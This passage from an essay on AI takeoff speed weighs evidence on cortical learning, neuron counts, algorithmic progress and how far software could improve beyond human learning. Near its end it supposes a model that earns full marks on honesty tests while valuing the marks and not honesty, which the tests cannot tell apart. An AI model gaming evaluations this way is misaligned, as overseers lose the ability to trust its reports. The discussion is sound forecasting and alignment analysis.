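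Cannell cited the ferrets, along with blind people who navigate by echoes or learn to "see" through a device on the tongue, as decisive evidence against evolved modularity in the cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023) reviewed much of the same literature in *Against cortical reorganisation* and came close to the opposite conclusion. They count an area as reorganized only if it gets a new kind of input, performs a computation it could not perform before, and thereby contributes to behavior, and they say that reorganization in this sense doesn't exist.

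Their simplest example is a stroke in mice. Each whisker on a mouse's face has its own small patch of cortex. When researchers destroyed one patch, the neighboring cells that seemed to take over its whisker had already responded to that whisker before the stroke. Plucking all the other whiskers strengthened those cells' responses, but no new cells began to respond. Likewise, some children who have a stroke in the left hemisphere around birth later use the right hemisphere for language, but the matching areas on the right are active during language in healthy people too. Most children who have such strokes never recover fully, which is hard to explain if young cortex can take on any function.

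Makin and Krakauer are just as skeptical that the visual cortex takes on a new function in blind people. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind people made in reading Braille. It disrupted reading more than stimulating the touch area for the reading hand did, which would be surprising if the visual cortex only supported touch processing. But later studies found that most of the activity is in higher visual areas, which may also respond to touch in sighted people.

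The ferrets are the hardest case for people who think the brain is a patchwork. They grant that the auditory cortex received new visual input and used it. They explain this by saying that auditory and visual cortex share the same basic circuits and so perform the same operation on whatever input arrives. Some cells in the auditory cortex may also have responded to light already. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* (2009) reports that some neurons there do so in ordinary ferrets, although Sharma and colleagues saw no such response when they imaged the primary auditory area of two normal animals.

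This explanation supports Cannell's view considerably, because universal learning more or less predicts a shared operation that works on any input. If every area can already perform that operation, no change of input will produce a "new" computation, and the cortex would fail Makin and Krakauer's test however general it was. Their review does count against the stronger claim that any piece of cortex can do any job. They point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the ferrets' visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure and matters more for planning and reasoning. The cortex also isn't perfectly uniform. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* (2013) compared 18 areas and found zones that differ in how neurons are distributed.

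### What fits in a genome

Both sides also appeal to the size of the genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The human genome holds about 10^9 bits. The cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and a full list of their connections would take at least 10^15 bits, a million times more. The comparison reverses for the worm *C. elegans*, whose genome holds about 2 × 10^8 bits, while a table of all possible connections among its 302 neurons needs only about 90,000.

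So human genes can't specify the cortex connection by connection. Cannell takes this as support for universal learning, arguing that a short set of instructions can build a learner but can't contain an adult's knowledge. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, starts from the same mismatch but argues for inborn structure. The genome contains rules for wiring, and a compact set of good rules can produce a lot of ability. A billion bits is about 125 megabytes, which leaves a lot of room for rules even though the rest of the body has to share it.

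Shuvaev and colleagues, who include Zador, tested this idea with artificial networks. One network, with about 600,000 adjustable numbers, learned to read handwritten digits. A second network, with only about 2,000, represented the genome. It took labels for any two neurons in the first network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the two in alternation, then used the small network to generate a new copy of the large one. Without further training, the copy read 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and about 10% for one with random connections.

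A short genome can therefore carry a specific skill. But this genome was only about 300 times smaller than the network it described, while human genes would have to compress the cortex a millionfold, so most of the cortex's detailed wiring must come from repeated patterns, chance or experience. The inborn skill was also narrow, as it didn't help the network learn to recognize pictures of clothing.

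### What animals and infants are born with

Animals have inborn abilities. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a newly hatched spider can hunt. Zador describes two species of deer mouse that dig differently shaped burrows. Pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Some of the evidence involves structures outside the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that most people mean by "cortex". The hippocampus, for example, begins to form a map of places the first time a rat pup explores outside the nest, before the pup could have learned how to make one.

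Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see any. In adults, damage to one small area of the cortex permanently impairs face recognition. Zador concludes that genes supply a scaffold and learning fills it in. In his view, people are born with circuits for faces but have to learn whose face is whose.

Cannell accepts that infants have inborn tastes, fears and reflexes, and places most of them in older parts of the brain, but says that big-brained, long-lived animals depend more on learning. A rabbit without a cortex can still move about fairly well, while a large primate can't. When a reader raised the effects of brain damage, he answered that destroying the tissue that stores a learned skill will destroy the skill, so such injuries are compatible with either account. This is a good reply about damage, but it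 doesn't explain why monkeys prefer faces they have never seen, or why the same area handles faces in different people, unless the "rough layout" he allows is quite detailed.

The disagreement is now mostly about how much of the brain is specialized, but for takeoff the part we use for research is what matters. Programming and algebra are too recent for us to have evolved mechanisms for them, so people must do them with general learning, mechanisms that evolved for something else, or both. Even if we fully understood how animals dig burrows and how people recognize faces, we might still not know how far human research ability is from the best possible.

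### Counting neurons

In the 2000s the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues began counting the neurons in different species by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), they report that the human brain has the mass, proportions and division of neurons between regions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. It stands out for its total number of neurons, usually given as 86 billion, with 16 billion of them in the cortex. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) repeats these figures, and *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) puts the total at about three times a gorilla's or an orangutan's.

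Cannell draws on this work when he calls the human brain "just a scaled up primate brain". The counts show that we don't need an unusual number or arrangement of neurons to explain human intelligence. Other things could still have changed, because two brains with the same number of neurons could be wired differently or learn by different rules.

The link between neuron counts and intelligence is also uncertain, partly because the counts themselves vary. Three studies of the human cortex produced averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Estimates for whales differ even more. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) describes earlier work that put more than 37 billion neurons in the cortex of a pilot whale, over twice the middle human estimate, while the soup method predicts about 3 billion. If the higher estimate is right, the species with the most cortical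 neurons isn't the best at science. Human brains would still be ordinary primate brains, but neuron counts would explain less of human intelligence.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky's main historical argument for steep returns is that natural selection turned apes into humans quickly. Evolving *Homo sapiens* from the earlier human *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from the ape-like *Australopithecus*. Each step brought large gains, even though natural selection works by random variation. If gains had been getting sharply harder to find, he argued, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

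He made a related argument from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. A mutation might let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, later generations would keep using less energy and brains would shrink. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky says this is evidence that the returns did not fall off sharply, but it doesn't give a figure for them. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours, which suggests there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in our recent past.

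The evolutionary record is weaker evidence against diminishing returns than it first appears. Yudkowsky thinks selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as our ancestors became more social and inventive. If so, the later steps took more selection than their length in years suggests, and returns could have been diminishing all along.

Cannell's explanation is scale. He estimates that a brain about three times larger, learning through a childhood about three times longer, gave humans roughly ten times as much training as other primates, with some help from minor adjustments. He argues that this was enough to produce language, which accounts for the rest of the difference. His explanation allows for rapid AI progress, because computers scale much faster than primates. In 2002 Yudkowsky estimated that our ancestors' prefrontal cortex grew sixfold over five million years, and calculated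 that computing power, doubling every 18 months, would grow as much in 3.9 years. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about five years.

Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms explain most of the gap, rather than size. He argues that organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans should have evolved much sooner. The neuron counts fit Cannell's explanation more naturally, but they don't rule out Yudkowsky's.

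Cannell's claim that language was a one-time change is a more serious challenge. If much of our advantage over chimpanzees comes from sharing knowledge through language, that advantage is weak evidence of how much the next improvement in brains or algorithms would help.

Yudkowsky considered this objection at length in 2013 and replied that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. We share knowledge slowly, by talking and writing, and can't copy a skill from one brain to another as AIs could. He then raised the obvious counterargument that the first bit of sharing may be worth more than all the rest. A thousand creatures that pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but that doesn't mean a thousand that pass on everything would outdo a hundred million that pass on 1%. Against that, he pointed to the printing press, which had enormous effects even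 though it only improved on a kind of sharing that people already had.

Christiano gave another reply in *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection wasn't optimizing chimpanzees for science or technology, so it isn't surprising that a few changes greatly improved both once they began to matter. AI developers do aim at usefulness and test for it constantly, so they are less likely to miss such a large and easy gain until the last moment. This is a good reason to expect a smoother path than our ancestors took. But the lack of earlier selection for science also supports Yudkowsky on a different point. If evolution had so little time to select for scientific ability, human scientists are unlikely to be anywhere near the best possible.

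A one-time change in humans doesn't rule out a different one in machines, which have advantages that brains lack. But machines have had some of these advantages for years. For instance, every copy of a neural network has the skills the original acquired in training, and AI did not leap ahead when developers first copied one. The closest parallel to human culture would be AI systems that keep building on one another's discoveries about AI. That is recursive self-improvement, so we can't use the example of the apes to predict whether it would speed up. We need evidence about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces.

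### What large networks show about brains

Large neural networks have gone a long way toward settling whether one general learning method can produce many different abilities. They start with random connections and no built-in grammar module, yet one fairly simple learning method enables them to write, program and do mathematics. This supports Cannell's 2015 view that general learning would work, and it makes Yudkowsky's 2002 warning against looking for a single simple process look like poor engineering advice.

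This shows that general learning is enough to produce many human abilities. It doesn't show that people acquire them in the same way, though some features that networks learn do resemble those in the corresponding parts of the cortex. The clearest difference is that a child needs far less experience than a language model. Inborn structure is an obvious explanation, but a better learning rule could also explain it, and there isn't yet enough evidence to decide between them. If human brains do have inborn mechanisms for language or social life, their effects appear throughout the text that language models learn from, and a network could learn those effects without having the mechanisms built in.

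Zador wrote in 2019 that networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. He advised researchers to aim first for the intelligence of a mouse, because human reasoning is a recent and perhaps easy addition to a very old foundation. Networks have since become good at language and reasoning, although researchers did not build that foundation first. This counts against the idea that abstract thought depends on an animal's inborn equipment, though the networks may have gained some of the benefits of that equipment from humans. Networks also still learn less from each example than a child does, which leaves room for improvement. Whichever account of the brain is right, a method that learned as much from each example as a child does, and had a data center's worth of examples, could be far more capable than current systems.

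Discovering the cortex's learning rule, or how its synapses change with experience, would settle the matter. Engineers could run that rule in an artificial network with random initial connections and give it roughly what one child sees, hears and does. Cannell would be right about the brain if the network learned to reason like an adult, while Tooby and Cosmides would be right if certain abilities appeared only after somebody added special circuits for them. Researchers could then try to improve the rule using the same data and hardware, and directly measure the room for improvement that people now try to infer from ferrets and apes.

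## How much better learning algorithms could become

Ferrets and apes are indirect evidence about learning algorithms. We can also compare how much people and machines need in order to learn. If people need much less, better algorithms must exist, because brains already use one.

### A lifetime and a training run

Cannell put thirty years of brain activity at 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 to 5,000 times as much. GPT-5 came out a month later and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute, according to Anson Ho (2026), who writes for Epoch AI. Outsiders know little about the training compute of newer models. If the largest runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as they had before, those of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 200 to 20,000 times Cannell's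 estimate for the brain.

People learn from far less data than language models do. A person who hears and reads 50,000 words a day, which is a generous estimate, takes in about 550 million words over thirty years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which is 20,000 times as many. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell gives a higher figure for people because he counts thoughts instead of words. At about ten tokens of thought a second, a lifetime comes to 10 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 trained on 1,500 times as many.

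DeepSeek published enough detail for outsiders to calculate that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within Cannell's range for a human lifetime. So the model used roughly one lifetime of computation to process 20,000 lifetimes of words, while a brain does thousands of times more computation for every word it takes in. Cannell points out that developers could use the same compute to train either a network the size of a brain on one lifetime of data or a network a hundred times smaller for much longer. They had plenty of text, so they trained small networks on a lot of it.

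The gap in data therefore shows that a more data-efficient method exists, but not that it would need less computation. A takeoff on fixed hardware depends mainly on how much computation the method needs.

### Whether the comparison is fair

People learn from much more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. The optic nerves have about two million fibers. At one byte per fiber per second, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours deliver about 10^14 bytes, while 15 trillion tokens of text take up about 6 × 10^13. But most of what we see hardly changes from moment to moment, and people born blind learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so sight can't explain most of the gap. Action may explain more of it, since a child can test a guess or ask a question, while a model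 in its first stage of training can't choose what text it gets next.

People also inherit structure from evolution. The human genome has three billion letters at two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, roughly 80,000 times less than DeepSeek-V3's training text. That is too little for a comparable stock of facts. The genome can encode a good way of learning, but that would be part of the algorithm engineers are trying to match. Evolution had a long time to develop it, which is a reason to expect that engineers will find it hard to match, but this doesn't reduce how much learning algorithms could improve.

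A stronger objection is that people know far less than a language model, which can answer questions about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages. If a model needs 20,000 lifetimes of text to learn what thousands of specialists know, it may not be so inefficient per fact. A fairer test would give people and machines the same modest amount of material and compare what they could do with it.

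Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM contests have competed to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the early teens. On the first year's tests, which mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, the winning entry outscored models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to improve learning by presenting easy material before hard material mostly failed.

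In 2024, entries that used more training compute generally scored higher, so some of their success came from going over the same words many times. No entry that learned from both images and text beat the organizers' baseline models. In 2025, the organizers limited entrants to ten passes through the data. Some entries still beat the best methods from earlier years, and compute no longer fully explained the scores, which suggests that the methods had improved.

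A machine can therefore learn grammar well from no more words than a child hears. But nobody has produced a BabyLM model that can do research. The models are also tiny, so it isn't clear how much of what they lack is due to too little data and how much to too little compute.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Developers usually change the algorithm, the data and the amount of compute at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Researchers therefore compare algorithms by how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If the old algorithm needs C FLOP and the new one needs C/f, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of f. A developer who switches to the new algorithm and still uses C FLOP gets the performance the old one would reach with f × C FLOP, and researchers call this larger amount effective compute.

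The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold efficiency gain each year. Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to published results and assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate much lower.

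Newer estimates range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess in 2026 was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. That estimate includes gains from better data and from the later stages of training. The evidence is so thin that extrapolating from it can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 a month later with a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, software would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

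The cost of matching GPT-2 gives a steadier comparison because the target never changes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reports that it fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026, a factor of about 600 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Part of that drop came from chips that do the same arithmetic for less money. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, estimates that saving at about sixfold, and Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, at about tenfold. That leaves a factor of 60 to 100 for better software and data.

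The figure of 700 comes from Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR. It measures how much faster the same hardware could reach GPT-2's level, not how far the number of operations fell. METR (2026) compares it with Hans Gundlach's estimate that the cost fell only about 75-fold. Both researchers find that the operations required fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of between 27 and 41 over seven years. Whitfill's larger figure also includes gains from software that keeps chips busier and from arithmetic that uses fewer bits per number. An AI could make such improvements on fixed hardware, but they have a ceiling, as Byrnes notes. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, and a number can't have less than one bit.

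| What researchers compared | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of matching GPT-2, including cheaper chips (Karpathy) | 2019–2026 | 600 | 2.5 |
| Time to match GPT-2 on the same hardware (Whitfill) | 2019–2026 | 707 | 2.6 |
| Operations to match GPT-2, same data and model size (Gundlach) | 2019–2026 | about 30 | 1.6 |
| The same, with better choice and use of data (Gundlach) | 2019–2026 | about 300 | 2.3 |

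Gundlach's figures draw on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model that matches the smallest GPT-2 as quickly as possible on eight chips of a fixed type. Between May 2024 and March 2026, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR (2026) later found little sign that they were running out of ideas. The average gain from each record had held steady, and interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. Gundlach thinks the compute and data needed could still fall by several orders of magnitude, particularly if entrants could make bigger changes to the design. However, some of the tricks work only on small models, and a takeoff would involve much larger ones.

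### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in language models' efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older type of network, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

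They then trained networks of several sizes and found a much larger effect. Before 2017, language models were often LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. Today's leading models are based on the Transformer, which can process all the words in a passage at once. In the smallest experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM, and at a more demanding level of performance it needed a twenty-ninth. The advantage grew with scale, and the researchers estimate it was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017.

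The other important change was to the balance between network size and the amount of data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that led developers to make networks too large for their data. DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study corrected the rule in 2022, recommending about 20 tokens of data for each parameter, or adjustable number in the network. The correction mattered little for small models but considerably for large ones.

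Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352 and the corrected balance another 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated a long way to get these figures, applying results from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP to models near 10^23.

If this is right, algorithms can appear to improve even when nobody is inventing anything. Byrnes gives the example of a field that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only builds bigger models for seven years. If the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows tenfold as the models get bigger, the usual way of measuring progress will show an extra tenfold gain in algorithms, while a comparison with the original Transformer would show no gain.

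### How much comes from better data

Ho doubts that algorithms alone explain a tenfold yearly gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should have been about a million times more efficient, but their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better data accounts for much of the gain, an argument he takes from the researcher Beren Millidge. Early models learned from nearly raw web pages, while recent ones learn from filtered text, exercises written by paid experts and material generated by other models. AI companies spend billions of dollars on such data. Capabilities also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which the Transformer's advantage at larger scales can't easily explain.

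Some of the largest gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger network's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train that larger network. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability, but by itself it doesn't produce an AI more capable than the best one its developers already have.

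Gundlach is more skeptical about data quality. Karpathy matched GPT-2's smallest model with under 10 billion tokens, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used, but OpenAI had probably trained on the same small collection of text about ten times over. Gundlach thinks a larger collection of similar text would have saved much of the compute OpenAI used, and he credits better-quality text with a factor of only two to four. He finds the case for data quality stronger on specialized tests, such as advanced mathematics. That makes sense because a model can learn a great deal from a few thousand good solutions to problems that hardly appear on the web.

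### What this means on fixed hardware

A takeoff within months would have to rely mostly on chips that already exist. If past software gains appeared mainly because training runs kept growing, they might not continue at the same rate once the runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did in reality, but only 155-fold when compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the smaller gain came from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

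Cunningham and colleagues show how this could stop a takeoff. Most models of self-improvement assume that capability C is the quality of the algorithms A multiplied by training compute T:

C = A × T

With T fixed, C can keep rising as long as A does. They contrast this with an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough compute to use it:

C = min(A, T) × T

Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² however good the algorithms become. An AI could keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable until someone installed more chips.

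Two replies weaken this argument, though neither removes the problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they knew larger computers were coming. If AI researchers had a fixed amount of compute, they would look for methods that used it better. Forethought's note adds that the first AI able to automate research will probably run in data centers far larger than today's. Human researchers would have had little time to explore what works at that scale, so many large gains might remain to be found. That would make a takeoff more likely, but it's a guess, because nobody has been able to run the experiments.

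Better data could also help get around the limit on compute. AI systems can write exercises, build simulated environments and filter text without new chips, although this uses compute that could have gone into training or experiments. This approach works best where a computer can check the answers. In other subjects, a model that learns from its own output may reinforce its mistakes.

Ho thinks these findings make a software-driven explosion less likely than he had believed. He gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

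### Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, is the most detailed attempt to calculate how much AI software could improve. They conclude that when AI first becomes able to do all AI research, software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits.

They begin with the gap between that AI and a person. They assume that the AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train and that a human lifetime takes 10^24, which makes the person 10,000 times more efficient. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they widen this gap from four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six. Then they estimate how far human learning is from the best possible:

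| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning method | 3 to 30 |
| Faster, fuller communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

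Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden think the top figure is too high and may count some gains twice, so they reduce it to 10. Adding the gap between the AI and a person gives a range of 6 to 16.

The largest item in the table is also the least convincing. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, and Davidson and Houlden assume that it processes one piece of data a second, or about 10^9 in thirty years. Under the Chinchilla rule it would need 20 per synapse, about two million times more. From this they calculate that a smaller network with more data could match a brain using 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. That is roughly a thirtieth of what the largest version of GPT-2 probably used, and Transformers trained with so little compute are nowhere near human ability. The brain's learning method might be much better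 than a Transformer's and still benefit from more data, but then a rule based on Transformers gives us little reason to expect a gain of that size. The brain's shortage of data would also look much smaller if we counted ten thoughts a second, as Cannell does, or everything the eyes take in.

Without that item, the improvements on human learning total three to nine orders of magnitude. The remaining figures are mostly guesses, and multiplying them assumes that they don't overlap. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the actual gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. A similar overlap here would reduce three orders of magnitude to two. Communication between copies may not belong in the calculation, since it makes a team more productive without reducing the resources needed to train any of its members.

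The estimated gap between the AI and a person rests on better evidence, because people are a real example. But it still depends on an estimate for the brain like Cannell's and on a guess about an AI that nobody has built. Treating the gap as room for improvement also assumes that engineers can run something like the brain's method efficiently on chips, which store and move data very differently from the brain.

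Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty" in their forecast. The largest gain they document is about two orders of magnitude in three years, for matching GPT-2, so even six orders of magnitude would be far beyond anything on record. But a takeoff doesn't need the whole range. They assume effective compute has been growing tenfold a year, so six orders of magnitude would equal about six years of recent progress, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. Even three or four would take an AI that already matched human researchers far past them, if effective compute kept adding to ability as it has so far.

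### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Language models have gone beyond what people already know in mathematics, though Byrnes expects imitation to leave them near that limit. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The proof, which was checked by computer, shows that the equations describing fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

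These results show that AI can solve problems that defeated the best human specialists. Some of this success may come from the amount of work done. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work if an agent's hour is worth the same as a person's. But people had also spent a great many years on these problems, and repeating what others have tried isn't enough to produce a new construction. For a takeoff, it hardly matters whether AI gets ahead by having better ideas or many more ideas, as long as enough computation is available.

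The proofs show that ability can exceed the human level, but they are weaker evidence about how efficiently software could learn. A system may need far more examples than a person to become good at mathematics and still end up better than any person.

Mathematics is also unusually easy for a model to practice, because a proof checker can verify millions of its attempts without human help. People had already stated these problems and agreed that they mattered. Much of science, business and government has no such checker. A company's strategy may take years to fail, and even then its managers may disagree about why.

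AI research falls in between. A computer can measure within minutes whether a new method lowers a small model's error, but testing whether it still works in a model a million times larger takes an expensive training run. Choosing which ideas to test at that scale takes judgment, and there is less data for learning that judgment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect any "narrow" acceleration to come first in easily checked work, but they suggest it could spread. An AI good only at improving test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, and that algorithm could then learn the subjects where examples are scarce.

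### What would settle the size of the headroom

Researchers could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons with much larger models. One run of 10^23 FLOP would cost a few hundred thousand dollars in rented chips, which is a lot for a university but very little for an AI company. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing well below that scale, past gains would have come from more inventions than the study suggests, and a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle.

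AI companies could also publish how much their methods have improved at several fixed sizes of training run. They would need to exclude distillation from larger models and report gains from data separately. If efficiency at a fixed size is rising tenfold a year, better software could improve AI a great deal without new chips. If it is rising only 1.6-fold a year, as in the speedrun, human researchers would need about five years to achieve a tenfold gain, and AI researchers would have to work at least five times as fast to achieve it within a year.

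Testing whether software could match human learning would require a more ambitious version of BabyLM. Researchers would train a very large network on about 500 million words and as much video and practice as a person gets, then have it learn an unfamiliar science from a textbook. If it succeeded with 10^24 FLOP, software would have matched human learning, and any further gains would show how far learning algorithms can surpass the brain.

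## How different from human minds machine minds could be

An algorithm that learned better than the brain could still produce a mind much like ours. Yudkowsky expects AI to be deeply alien unless somebody works out how to prevent that, while Cannell expects it to think in recognizably human ways. They disagree about the space of possible minds and which part of it AI developers will reach.

### Sloman's map and Yudkowsky's dot

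The idea goes back at least to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*. According to Ball (2022), who quotes the paper, Sloman wanted researchers to compare what different systems can do, from thermostats and amoebas to squirrels, chimpanzees, children and computers, instead of looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected the comparison to reveal "a very richly structured space" with many gaps and many extremes.

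In 2008, Yudkowsky drew all of humanity as a tiny dot inside a larger region of minds that might develop from ours, which was in turn part of the region of minds in general. He wrote that two AI designs "might be less similar to each other than you are to ...". People and petunias share molecular machinery such as ATP synthase, whereas two AIs might have no such parts in common.

He concluded that we should distrust any claim about what all AIs will do. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a single B200 chip, yet as many as 2^(10^12) different minds could be specified in that many bits. That number has about 300 billion digits. Each of those minds is a chance to disprove a claim that all of them have some property, or to confirm a claim that at least one does.

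One reader objected that shared parts are a poor measure of similarity. An English novel and an English menu both contain the word "the", but the novel has more in common with a Russian novel. Two AIs could likewise have no parts in common and still solve problems in much the same way.

Few people dispute that the space of possible minds is large. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a program and argues that there are infinitely many. The result isn't surprising on that definition, since a program that has memorized one more fact is a different program.

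### Three claims in one

People who appeal to the vastness of mind space often run three claims together:

- The space of possible minds is very large, and human minds fill a tiny part of it.
- Training an AI amounts to landing in a more or less random part of that space.
- The space contains designs that are far better than the human one.

The range of possible minds matters to the speed of a takeoff only if it includes designs far better than ours. Without such designs, an AI could improve only by running faster, growing larger or being copied. If there are many such designs, an AI could far surpass us while still thinking much as we do, but with a better memory or a better way of learning.

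The size of the space of possible minds doesn't show that better designs exist. For example, none of the programs a trillion bits long can reliably sort five items with only six pairwise comparisons, because six comparisons can distinguish at most 64 cases and five items can come in 120 orders. Yudkowsky allowed for this by limiting his claim to properties that are logically consistent. But we can't determine by counting possible minds whether any could learn a science from a tenth of the evidence a person needs. Better evidence comes from comparing how much evidence people and machines need to learn, and from AI's recent results in mathematics, which show that mach ​ines' ability can exceed ours.

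How dangerous a takeoff would be depends partly on whether the claims about size and randomness are true. If training produced a mind at random, an AI would share human values only by chance.

### Where a search ends up

We can infer little about where a search will end from the size of the space it searches. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the argument from mind space to one that creationists use against evolution. They calculate that the chance of some biological structure forming at random is, say, one in 10^77, and conclude that evolution couldn't have produced it. But evolution keeps proteins that work and modifies them, rather than drawing each one at random. The proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, so evolution could easily get one from the other, although either would be very improbable from scratch.

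AI developers don't draw minds at random either. The closest thing to a random draw is a large neural network before training, and it produces noise. It becomes useful only through training on particular data toward particular targets, and developers usually start from methods that have worked before.

Gyges is right that a random draw is the wrong model, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have sometimes invited the criticism. Gyges quotes one passage that describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours "no matter how it was trained". A better version of the argument counts only the minds that would do well in training. Suppose a model gets full marks for honesty on every test. It might value either honesty or full marks. Both kinds of model behave identically until honesty stops earning marks, so the tests can't distinguish them. To learn which kind developers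 are likely to get, we have to study how training works.

### Cannell's distillation argument

Cannell says the width of mind space doesn't matter at all, because engineers have in effect been copying human minds. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he compares training language models to distillation, with human brains as the networks being copied and the internet as a huge collection of their outputs. A model that learns to predict that text therefore becomes a partial copy of the minds that wrote it. He thinks this explains why language models are susceptible to flattery and share many of our biases, and why they had trouble multiplying numbers when he was writing in 2023.

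The copy must be rougher than in ordinary distillation, where an engineer can give the original network any input and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The web preserves what people finally wrote, but not most of what they saw, felt, or considered and rejected.

Critics also reply that a model can predict people without being like them. Much of what people write depends on things outside their minds. To predict a published table of chemical measurements, for example, a model would need to know chemistry that the chemist learned only by doing the experiment. The same model also has to predict physicists, novelists, liars and spammers, so it can't simply have the character of any one of them.

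This reply weakens the idea that AI will have human motives more than the idea that it will have human concepts. A model would struggle to predict an argument about fairness without some grasp of what people mean by fairness, but it could have that grasp without caring about fairness.

### Pope on thin strands

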